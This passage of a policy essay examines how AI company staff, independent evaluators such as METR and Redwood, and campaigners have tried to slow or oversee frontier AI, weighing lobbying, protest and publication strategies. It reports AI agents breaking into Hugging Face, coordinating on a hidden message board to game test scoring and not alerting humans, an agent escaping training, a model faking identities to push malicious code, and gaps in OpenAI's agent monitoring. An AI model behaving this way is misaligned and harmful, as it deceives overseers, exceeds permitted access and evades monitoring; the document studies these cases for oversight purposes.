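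The individual warnings deserve more trust than the corporate ones. Coxon gave up equity. Two months before their employer sold shares, Hubinger and Marks said publicly that it had no solution to its central safety problem. They may have faced little risk of being fired, because their chief executive largely agreed with them, but they had nothing obvious to gain.

The executives claim both that advanced AI could escape human control and that their own company should keep building it because others would be less careful. The first claim is awkward for a company that sells AI, while the second is very convenient. A reader can accept the first on the strength of the warnings and still want much better evidence for the second.

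### What changed, and whether warnings or incidents changed it

The table lists the main changes at the companies by the start of December, along with the company's stated reason for each change or the event that came just before it.

| Change | When | Reason or preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development | After the July break-in | The break-in at Hugging Face |
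| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | September | An AI agent escaped from a training environment |
| Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access | September | The break-in and AI's growing role in building AI |
| Six companies signed the White House accord | September | Companies had disclosed hacking by their own models |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | Announced in November | Security and alignment; Anthropic says no incident prompted it |
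| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | November | AI's growing role in building AI |

OpenAI (twice) and Anthropic paused training while they investigated specific break-ins, so those incidents are the more direct cause of the pauses. Nolan writes that the companies took steps to pause training partly in response to growing concern among researchers, including the July statement. That's plausible, because managers may find it hard to ignore hundreds of their own staff.

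Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but neither company paused development. By 2026 the warnings were somewhat stronger, but the bigger difference was that AI agents had attacked other companies.

The accord also matches the incidents more closely than it does the warnings. Its signatories promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The November election may have been a factor too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll came after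 both the warnings and many of the disclosures, so it can't show which of them caused the worry.

Anthropic's training delay is the best candidate for an effect of the warnings alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible concern about one. But only weeks earlier, he had named the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to slow down. Executives also seem to have taken their wording from the staff statement. Amodei called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked to the statement, and Altman adopted the word "pacing" the same weekend. However, Amodei had signed the statement himself, so the idea may not have passed from staff to executives.

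Outside the United States, governments mostly responded with declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), though he has no power to compel them.

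The July signatories had asked the United States to support an international effort. The closest the White House came was taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an attack by runaway AI agents, but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

Incidents and warnings are hard to separate completely, because most people learned about the incidents from the companies, and someone had to explain why a break-in mattered when it hurt nobody.

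## Independent evaluators and the price of access

Some of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from outside organisations that the companies had given access. An independent evaluator sees secret information without working for the developer, so in theory it is well placed to raise an alarm. But it sees only what the developer shows it, and has usually promised to keep that confidential.

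METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has been unusually open about these terms. It is also modest about its role. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it has never meant to claim that it audits anyone or provides "meaningful oversight or accountability".

### What evaluators agree to

When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, it said that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the text. METR went through a similar process before publishing its review (METR, 2025) of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had not told METR what risk thresholds it used or how it had chosen them.

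METR got better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. None could veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information from it. A company could also leave the study silently at any time before approving the use of that information, so if one had left after an alarming result, readers might never have known.

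METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with the companies affected these terms and some of its later decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, which a careful evaluator might do anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which is a greater loss to readers because an official with limited time needs to know which company to worry about most.

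METR doesn't take payment from developers for such assessments, but it accepts free credits to use their models. While investigating OpenAI's agents in August, it used about $400,000 worth in six days, an amount few non-profits could easily pay themselves.

A reader commented under the *Frontier Risk Report* that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is mostly right, but developers also gain credibility from outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions METR's work alongside that of the security company CrowdStrike. If METR publicly refused to work on a developer's terms, the developer would lose some of that credibility.

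### The August investigation of OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including how training had produced the agents' motives (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation, and the two sides settled on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI added the seventh question, on whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

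The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it says agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. OpenAI first planned to have them on its premises for two days and gave them about 80 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. They asked for more and soon had about 285. When they warned that these seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI ran its own check and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back for a third visit and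 gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered just over 90% of the activity.

OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have held the evaluators to the original two days. But the evaluators had no right to the extra data, and had already told OpenAI they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps.

The three evaluators also could not question the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that made up the other 5%. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

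The 91-page report by Wijk and colleagues came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' secret message board at a conference. Wijk and colleagues added that about 1,200 agents had used it and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scoring them. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

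### What redactions do to a reader's ability to check

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the August report except a general description of its scope and terms. It sent redactions on three dates in August. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in public, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

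The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". METR had made a similar statement in the *Frontier Risk Report*, with the caveat that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called "a subjective judgment call". The companies had also removed several details that supported its main claims, without any note marking the removals. Readers therefore can't fully check the evidence for METR's conclusions or know how much of it is missing.

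An evaluator can partly make up for redactions in a developer's report by reading the hidden passages and judging whether the redactions are justified. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and found the redactions "justified on balance". That is better than the developer's word alone, though readers still have to trust METR.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* replied that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because access and free credits depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That goes too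 far, since the investigators pressed for much better data and published a long list of what OpenAI had kept out of scope. But the commenter is right that OpenAI decides whether to invite investigators again.

### The October report on OpenAI's monitoring

While the August investigation was getting under way, METR and Redwood were testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of each organisation had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitoring settings, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Wijk and colleagues had less access, since they could only request data. The testing also meant that METR could lose two projects if it fell out with OpenAI.

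*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a 61-page report that went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the red-teaming exercise ended. *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (Reuters, 2026) reports several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. Rein and Kaufman also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error.

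Publishing late and leaving things out made sense because full details of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model that came across them. But outsiders who read only the summary can't easily judge how serious the gaps were.

OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR probably deserves credit for the specific repairs, because it found the flaws. The wider monitoring is harder to credit to METR, since OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise and had just suffered the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*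 (2026) notes that METR also said the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage".

Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week exercise earlier in the year. METR (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in that exercise too, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published in March. Private reporting works well for this kind of problem because the developer wants a working monitor and can repair a flaw without giving up a product. An evaluator who concluded that a company should not release a model would find it much harder to persuade the company.

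### The AI Security Institute's disclosure

Britain's AI Security Institute is the government body that Rishi Sunak announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute publicly called this "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

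The institute reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions, in 10 of the runs. IT Brief UK reports that the institute linked 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals don't show which model was more likely to misbehave unless both had the same number of runs. Still, the institute named the models and counted their failures separately, the kind of comparison that METR had tried not to encourage.

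In October the institute published a longer account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Its researchers had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not make the model attack less often. That month Anthropic, which had promised its own assessment of the transcripts, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

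The institute is a state body and doesn't depend on money from donors or developers, which may help explain its bluntness. But it was reporting on its own test, which it had run with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so it was also admitting a failure of its own. Britain has no AI law that forces developers to give the institute access, so it too has to stay on reasonable terms with them. Its disclosure is therefore only weak evidence that a state evaluator would publish something a developer wanted to keep secret.

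Private evaluators can have their own accidents to report. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in evaluations that one outside partner built, after a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet.

### What an evaluator risks by warning a regulator

Suppose an outside evaluator, rather than an employee, discovers the danger in the pathogen example, where the developer has broken no law. The evaluator wants to tell California's Attorney General but has signed a confidentiality agreement.

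SB 53 would not protect the evaluator, because legislators dropped contractors from the bill. The developer could sue for breach of contract. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials might not apply, since it covers only suspected violations of law. A judge might refuse to enforce a contract that required secrecy about a danger to thousands of people, but a small non-profit would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

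Ordinary whistleblower law wouldn't help METR's staff much either, because the threat comes from the developer and not from their own employer. The developer can sue METR or stop inviting it.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors, but it isn't clear that an unpaid evaluator counts as one. METR refuses developers' money, which makes it more credible but could leave it with less protection. Ganz and Koch's proposal to protect outside assessors would largely solve this if the law covered unpaid ones too.

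### Contract terms or a legal right to report

The best argument for leaving these terms to private contracts is that developers give evaluators access voluntarily. A company that expects an evaluator to report it to the authorities may show it less, or not invite evaluators at all. Private negotiation has also made some progress, as four companies gave up any veto over the *Frontier Risk Report*.

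Developers also have good reasons to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and used credits worth about $600,000. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, a bug left some sensitive model output exposed. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses. A developer could reasonably ask any evaluator to hold less sensitive information and protect it better.

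A developer's review can also catch mistakes. During the August investigation, the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used for analysis left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. An evaluator who rushed a result like that to a regulator could cause a false alarm.

These arguments justify limits on what evaluators publish, but they are much weaker reasons to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator in confidence. A law could give evaluators a narrow right to report severe dangers to a named agency, prevent contracts from removing that right, and leave everything else to negotiation. It could require the evaluator to give the developer a short time to reply before reporting, except in an emergency. Competitors would learn nothing as long as the agency kept the report secret.

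Such a right would protect an evaluator from a lawsuit but not from losing access, which is the harder problem. If developers responded by inviting fewer evaluators, regulators might know less than before. The LessWrong commenter who objected to OpenAI's terms suggested avoiding this by making investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States whether or not the airline wants it to.

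Compulsory audits, which legislators dropped from SB 53, would do something similar before an accident. A developer could still choose its auditor, and might prefer a lenient one, but it could not avoid a critical report by refusing to invite any auditor.

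## How the options compare and affect one another

The options differ in cost, in results and in how much they limit later action. An evaluator that publishes a developer's secrets may permanently lose its access, while somebody who signs an open letter can sign another one next month.

| Option and case | Information needed | Who bears the cost | Speed | Can it be repeated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
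| Private advice: the Franck Report | Secret facts and expertise | The scientists, if they break secrecy | Days to write | Only until officials decide | No visible effect on the bombing |
| Private advice: CeSIA | Expertise | The organisation and its donors | Weeks or months | Yes, until the advisers leave | Questions in a G7 document |
| Briefing legislators: ControlAI | Public arguments | Donors | About two years so far | Yes | More than 125 supporters, and a bill with little chance |
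| Campaigning over a bill: May-Johnson, SB 1047, SB 53 | Public arguments and draft wording | Campaign groups, which opponents may subpoena | Two months to two years | Yes, in each session | One bill stopped, one vetoed, one weaker law |
| Election spending: the 2026 midterms | None | Donors | One election cycle | At every election | Bores lost; votes in the new Congress still to come |
| Open letters, 2023 to 2025 | Public evidence | Hardly anyone | Days to publish, months to have an effect | Easily | Leaders quoted one; no pause or ban |
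| Warnings from AI company staff, 2026 | Inside knowledge, without secrets | Mostly those who resign | Weeks | Yes, but each person can resign only once | Pauses and a voluntary accord, mostly after break-ins |
| Leaking: OpenAI's exit papers | Confidential documents | The leakers | Six days | Rarely | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Leaking and reporting: Frances Haugen | Confidential documents | Haugen | Two weeks for a first response, years for laws | Rarely | A product paused; no US federal law within three years |
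| Reporting to a regulator: the SEC complaint | Evidence of a breach of law | The employee, with some protection | Often years | If there is a new breach | No public ruling |
| Outside testing: METR | Access that the developer grants | The evaluator, which may lose access | Weeks or months | While access lasts | Specific flaws repaired |

The fastest changes, such as the end of OpenAI's exit terms and the repairs to its monitoring, were also narrow. Demands for a pause or a ban drew signatures and speeches but did not lead to a law. The results for private lobbying are the least reliable in the table, because lobbyists rarely announce their failures.

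When someone speaks out, colleagues who said nothing can lose their influence too. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives lose interest in a safety team, some of its members go public, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation. This is one reason why people who work quietly worry about others speaking out.

### Holly Elmore's case for public pressure

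Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety organisations were playing an "inside game" of working within the institutions they wanted to change, and had neglected the "outside game" of protests, petitions and other public pressure. In her view, this made sense while most people thought of AI risk as science fiction. But after ChatGPT came out, polls showed that most Americans wanted to slow AI down, and she thought campaigners should use that support.

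Elmore's main comparison is with animal welfare. Some groups work with meat companies, while the Humane League campaigns against them and Direct Action Everywhere might break into a farm at night to film the animals. This gives companies a good reason to reach an agreement with the more reasonable groups. Elmore expected public pressure to help AI evaluators in the same way, and gave the example of ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR. If the public demanded outside testing, ARC would have less reason to fear losing access to developers' models, and developers might even beg it to evaluate them.

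Elmore wants an indefinite global pause on the development of the most advanced models. She also thinks a pause is a good campaign demand because it is short, hard to misread, and gives politicians less to get wrong than a complicated proposal would. A pause would also put the burden on developers to prove their models safe, rather than on critics to prove them dangerous.

She thought the biggest risk was that AI would become a partisan issue, and that this would happen whether or not safety groups campaigned in public. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to pause AI and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. In September 2026 Trump took the opposite position and called the danger a hoax. He was responding largely to warnings from AI companies' own leaders and staff, which suggests that avoiding street protests would not have kept AI out of party politics.

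Insiders' victories have also proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and that the EU moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Pressure from many angry voters might have made both decisions harder, though climate campaigners have that support and still lose policies when governments change.

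### Anton Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement would probably escape the control of the people who built it. Few people will join because of a technical argument about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to appeal to anger about jobs, the environment or large technology companies. Members who joined for those reasons might later take over.

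He also thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a movement because its demands have to keep changing as researchers learn which policies would help, and people who have committed themselves to specific demands may see any change as a betrayal. By 2025, he writes, a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would have had an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can measure their progress by counting deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

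Leicht also worries that organisers could discredit existing support. He argues that when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year building that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous.

He also expects the public and officials to blame respectable organisations for what protesters do. AI safety had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor who went to prison for fraud. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist who, according to Transformer, was reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, but opponents could still use such an incident against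 groups that were not involved.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for real people with a specific concern, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against sexual images of children.

The 2026 elections support Leicht's prediction about simpler causes. Voters turned against data centres, a local and concrete issue, while AI in general decided few votes. His argument about astroturf looks weaker. David Sacks called the warnings of September 2026 a "psyop" even though they came from AI companies' own staff and executives, so opponents will evidently make this charge even without a mass movement. Public pressure also worked in the Senate vote that Leicht cites. By his own account, that pressure reached senators partly through Steve Bannon, so he and Elmore disagree less about whether pressure works than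 about who should organise it.

Some campaigners want a broader coalition than either PauseAI or Encode. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and looking for common ground, for example on the concentration of power. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement can contain many quarrelling groups because they all want to limit warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have no obvious shared goal of that kind.

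### Moderates and radicals

Quiet work may also keep the people who do it better informed. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls people who want burdensome restrictions on AI, such as a pause, "radicals", and those who look for precautions light enough that companies might accept them "moderates". He is a moderate, and spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff. They know the subject well, so they notice when he is bluffing and attack the weak parts of his arguments. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them.

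Shlegeris argues that radicals mostly speak to politicians and a public who know little about AI and have little time to spend on it, so radicals are rewarded for being confident and attention-grabbing rather than accurate. He still supports many radical projects and doesn't conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He also accepts that working with company staff can make moderates too friendly towards the companies.

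Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, replied that moderates had made some very bad forecasts. One influential estimate from people he counts as moderates put the median date for human-level AI around 2050. He thinks people in these circles choose beliefs that sound reasonable to their colleagues. Another commenter answered that he was confusing moderate beliefs with moderate methods, because someone can expect a catastrophe and still think small requests are the best way to prevent it.

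Shlegeris is probably right that an expert audience catches more mistakes. But a campaigner also needs an audience with the power to act. Staff at one company can install a better monitoring system, but they can't make a competitor slow down. A campaigner who wants that has to persuade legislators, even if they know little about AI.

### Whether safety researchers should speak publicly

Some researchers at AI companies would privately prefer a ban on the technology their employers are trying to build. Bagiński and Buteau argue in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that these researchers should say so publicly while keeping their jobs. Their silence makes it harder to learn how many insiders are worried. It also makes it easier for people who join for money or prestige to claim they are there for safety. Bagiński and Buteau want other safety researchers to praise those who speak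 out and to distrust the motives of those who join without speaking out.

A researcher at Google DeepMind preferred writing internal memos to making a public statement, which he thought would probably either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He also thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and he doubted that a few more names would matter when Geoffrey Hinton had already warned the public. Companies also control which employees may talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, so an employee who embarrassed the company might not get permission again.

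One advocate of a global ban, who had written a book calling for it, replied that silence misleads policymakers. Elected officials had told him that AI researchers would behave differently if they really believed in the danger. He thought that if even 12 respected people at one company spoke out, they could make it easier for others to do so, and eventually for its chief executive. If a company stopped a safety researcher from mentioning such views in public, he thought the researcher should consider leaving and saying why.

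The DeepMind researcher said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees publicly asked for everyone to stop, including their own company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, but it asked only for the means to slow down, so it doesn't prove him wrong. Events that September fit the author's prediction better. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon while still employed at Anthropic, and chief executives soon called for a slower pace. But the Hugging Face break-in had made such views much easier to express, and someone at a less sympathetic company would still run the risks the DeepMind researcher described.

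### Money and the status quo in US lobbying

The best evidence on lobbying comes from five political scientists who studied 98 randomly selected policy issues in Washington around 2000. They interviewed more than 300 people and collected information on over 1,200 organisations. The random selection is a great strength because studies of lobbying usually look at one or two famous battles, which may be famous because they were unusual.

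Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, compared each organisation's resources with whether it got what it wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly and 0 would mean no such relationship. They also compared opposing sides on the issues where this was possible. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance.

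One of their cases shows how a well-funded campaign can fail even when nobody organises against it. Telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Only two members of the House voted against abolishing it in May 2000. But the Senate had other priorities, and a last attempt failed in October when the President vetoed the larger bill that included the repeal, for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the tax cut no longer had any chance of passing.

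*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, though when policy did change, it usually changed a lot. It also found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. People who want change have to get past every committee and crowded agenda, and their opponents win if any one of these stops them.

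Money may still help lobbyists despite these findings. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which makes any advantage of wealth harder to detect. A threatened industry may also spend heavily because it expects to lose. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few long-established groups may still get their way, even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. Existing policy also reflects earlier battles, so a wealthy industry may only need to defend what it has already won.

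For AI safety groups, the bias towards existing policy matters more than the spending totals. Most of them want new laws, so they should expect to fail more often than not, even with good arguments and generous donors. The same bias protects a law once it has passed, as opponents of SB 53 have found in Congress. A weak law may be worth more than its text suggests, although the bias will also make it harder to strengthen.

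When Leech and colleagues compared opposing sides, mid-level allies in government were the only resource associated with success. This supports patiently looking for officials who already agree, as campaigners did with Scott Wiener. It also supports coalitions, because business groups often provided the money while citizens' groups brought members and a better public image.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

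Elmore's example of the farm break-ins depends on a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme group changes how people see a moderate one. The moderate group may look more reasonable by comparison, or people may blame it for what the extreme group does.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this. The first, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, and the second, on the climate, had 1,656. Participants first read about one campaign group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and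 rated that group.

Support for the moderate group was slightly higher when the other group had used extreme tactics. It rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the second, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in each case. The extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them by much more. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain.

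The researchers also found that extreme demands had almost no effect on support for the moderate group. This is evidence against the idea that asking for a pause makes smaller requests look reasonable. PauseAI has a radical demand but doesn't allow its members to break the law, so the experiments give little reason to think that it makes SB 53's supporters look more moderate or that it harms them.

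A study of a real protest points in the same direction. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's early write-up of the results.

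The protest probably caused only part of that increase, because the UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. The researchers checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more favourable to Friends of the Earth. For each extra point of awareness, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points and identification with it by 0.14. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link is causal, it explains about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or a third. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies.

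Other experiments are less encouraging for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 people in France, by far the largest of these samples. Reading about extreme protests made them less supportive of the protesters and of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not benefit a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports on two experiments. A radical group increased support for moderates in the first, with 485 people, but in the second, with 455, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

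The harm to the wider cause also varies between studies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. In both, extreme climate protests put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the movement or for climate action. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes six earlier experiments, which found that extreme protests made people identify less with a movement. Two of the three researchers behind those experiments, Willer and Feinberg, also worked on the 2022 experiments that found a benefit for moderates.

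Extreme tactics therefore reliably hurt the groups that use them, while any benefit to moderates is small and may not appear at all. Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals, but he doubts that AI safety groups could stay separate, because the same donors might fund both. None of these experiments included an opponent who publicised such links, and Simpson and colleagues think one could weaken or even reverse the benefit. The experiments also measured public opinion, whereas a minister's adviser may know who funds whom. A quiet lobbying group that wants to avoid blame for protests therefore needs separate funding as well as a separate name.

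### A worked decision: when should an evaluator go public?

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious danger in a developer's model. The evaluator can tell the developer privately, publish the finding, or report privately first and publish if the developer ignores the report. The numbers below are invented to show how the decision works.

Let B be the value of fixing the danger and L the value of the evaluator's future access to the developer's models. A private report leads to a fix with probability 0.3 and never ends the evaluator's access. Publication leads to a fix with probability 0.5 but has a 0.6 chance of ending access.

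An evaluator that starts privately has a 0.7 chance of having to publish. Its total chance of getting a fix is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and its chance of losing access is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

| Plan | Chance of a fix | Chance of losing access | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report privately and stop there | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3B |
| Publish at once | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5B − 0.6L |
| Report privately, publish if ignored | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.65B − 0.42L |

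Publishing at once adds 0.2B to the private plan's value but subtracts 0.6L, so it is better than staying private only if B is more than 3L. Reporting privately and then publishing adds 0.35B and subtracts 0.42L, so it is better than staying private if B is more than 1.2L. It is always better than publishing at once, because it has a higher chance of success and a lower chance of losing access.

That last result assumes that waiting does no harm. The next table assumes instead that a private report still leads to a quick fix when it works, but that a fix after late publication is worth less because people are already using the model. It sets B at 10 and L at 2.

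| Plan | Delay costs nothing | Late fix loses half its value | Late fix loses three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report privately and stop there | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Publish at once | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Report privately, publish if ignored | 5.66 | 3.91 | 3.04 |

Starting privately is only slightly better than publishing at once when a late fix loses half its value, and publishing at once is clearly best when it loses three-quarters. With these probabilities, starting privately and publishing later is never the best plan if a late fix loses more than 60% of its value. The evaluator should then publish at once if B is more than 3L and otherwise stay private.

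Private fixes can be slow too. If delay halves the value of every fix that begins with a private report, the evaluator should publish at once whenever B is more than about 1.7L. Giving the developer a short deadline to respond would reduce this loss. An evaluator that announces the deadline in advance might also get more private fixes, though the developer could resent the threat.

The most doubtful assumption is that publication still has a 0.5 chance of working after a private report has failed, because a developer that ignores a private warning may be unusually stubborn. If every developer that would respond to a private report would also respond to publication, those developers account for 0.3 of publication's 0.5 chance of success, leaving 0.2 for developers that ignore private reports. In that case, reporting privately first and publishing if that fails has the same 0.5 chance of success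 as publishing at once, and it beats staying private only if B is more than 2.1L, rather than 1.2L. The evaluator can also tolerate less delay, because waiting is never best once it destroys more than 30% of a late fix's value.

The value of access depends on what the evaluator would do with it. Suppose continued access would reveal more dangers of the same size, and the evaluator would report each one privately with the same 0.3 chance of success. Each future danger adds 0.3B to L. If the evaluator expects to find one more, B is about 3.3L, so even publishing at once is better than staying private. If it expects two, B is about 1.7L, which justifies publishing, but only after a private report has failed. If it expects three, B is about 1.1L and it should stay private. An evaluator that keeps quiet to protect its access should therefore be able to say what it expects to find.

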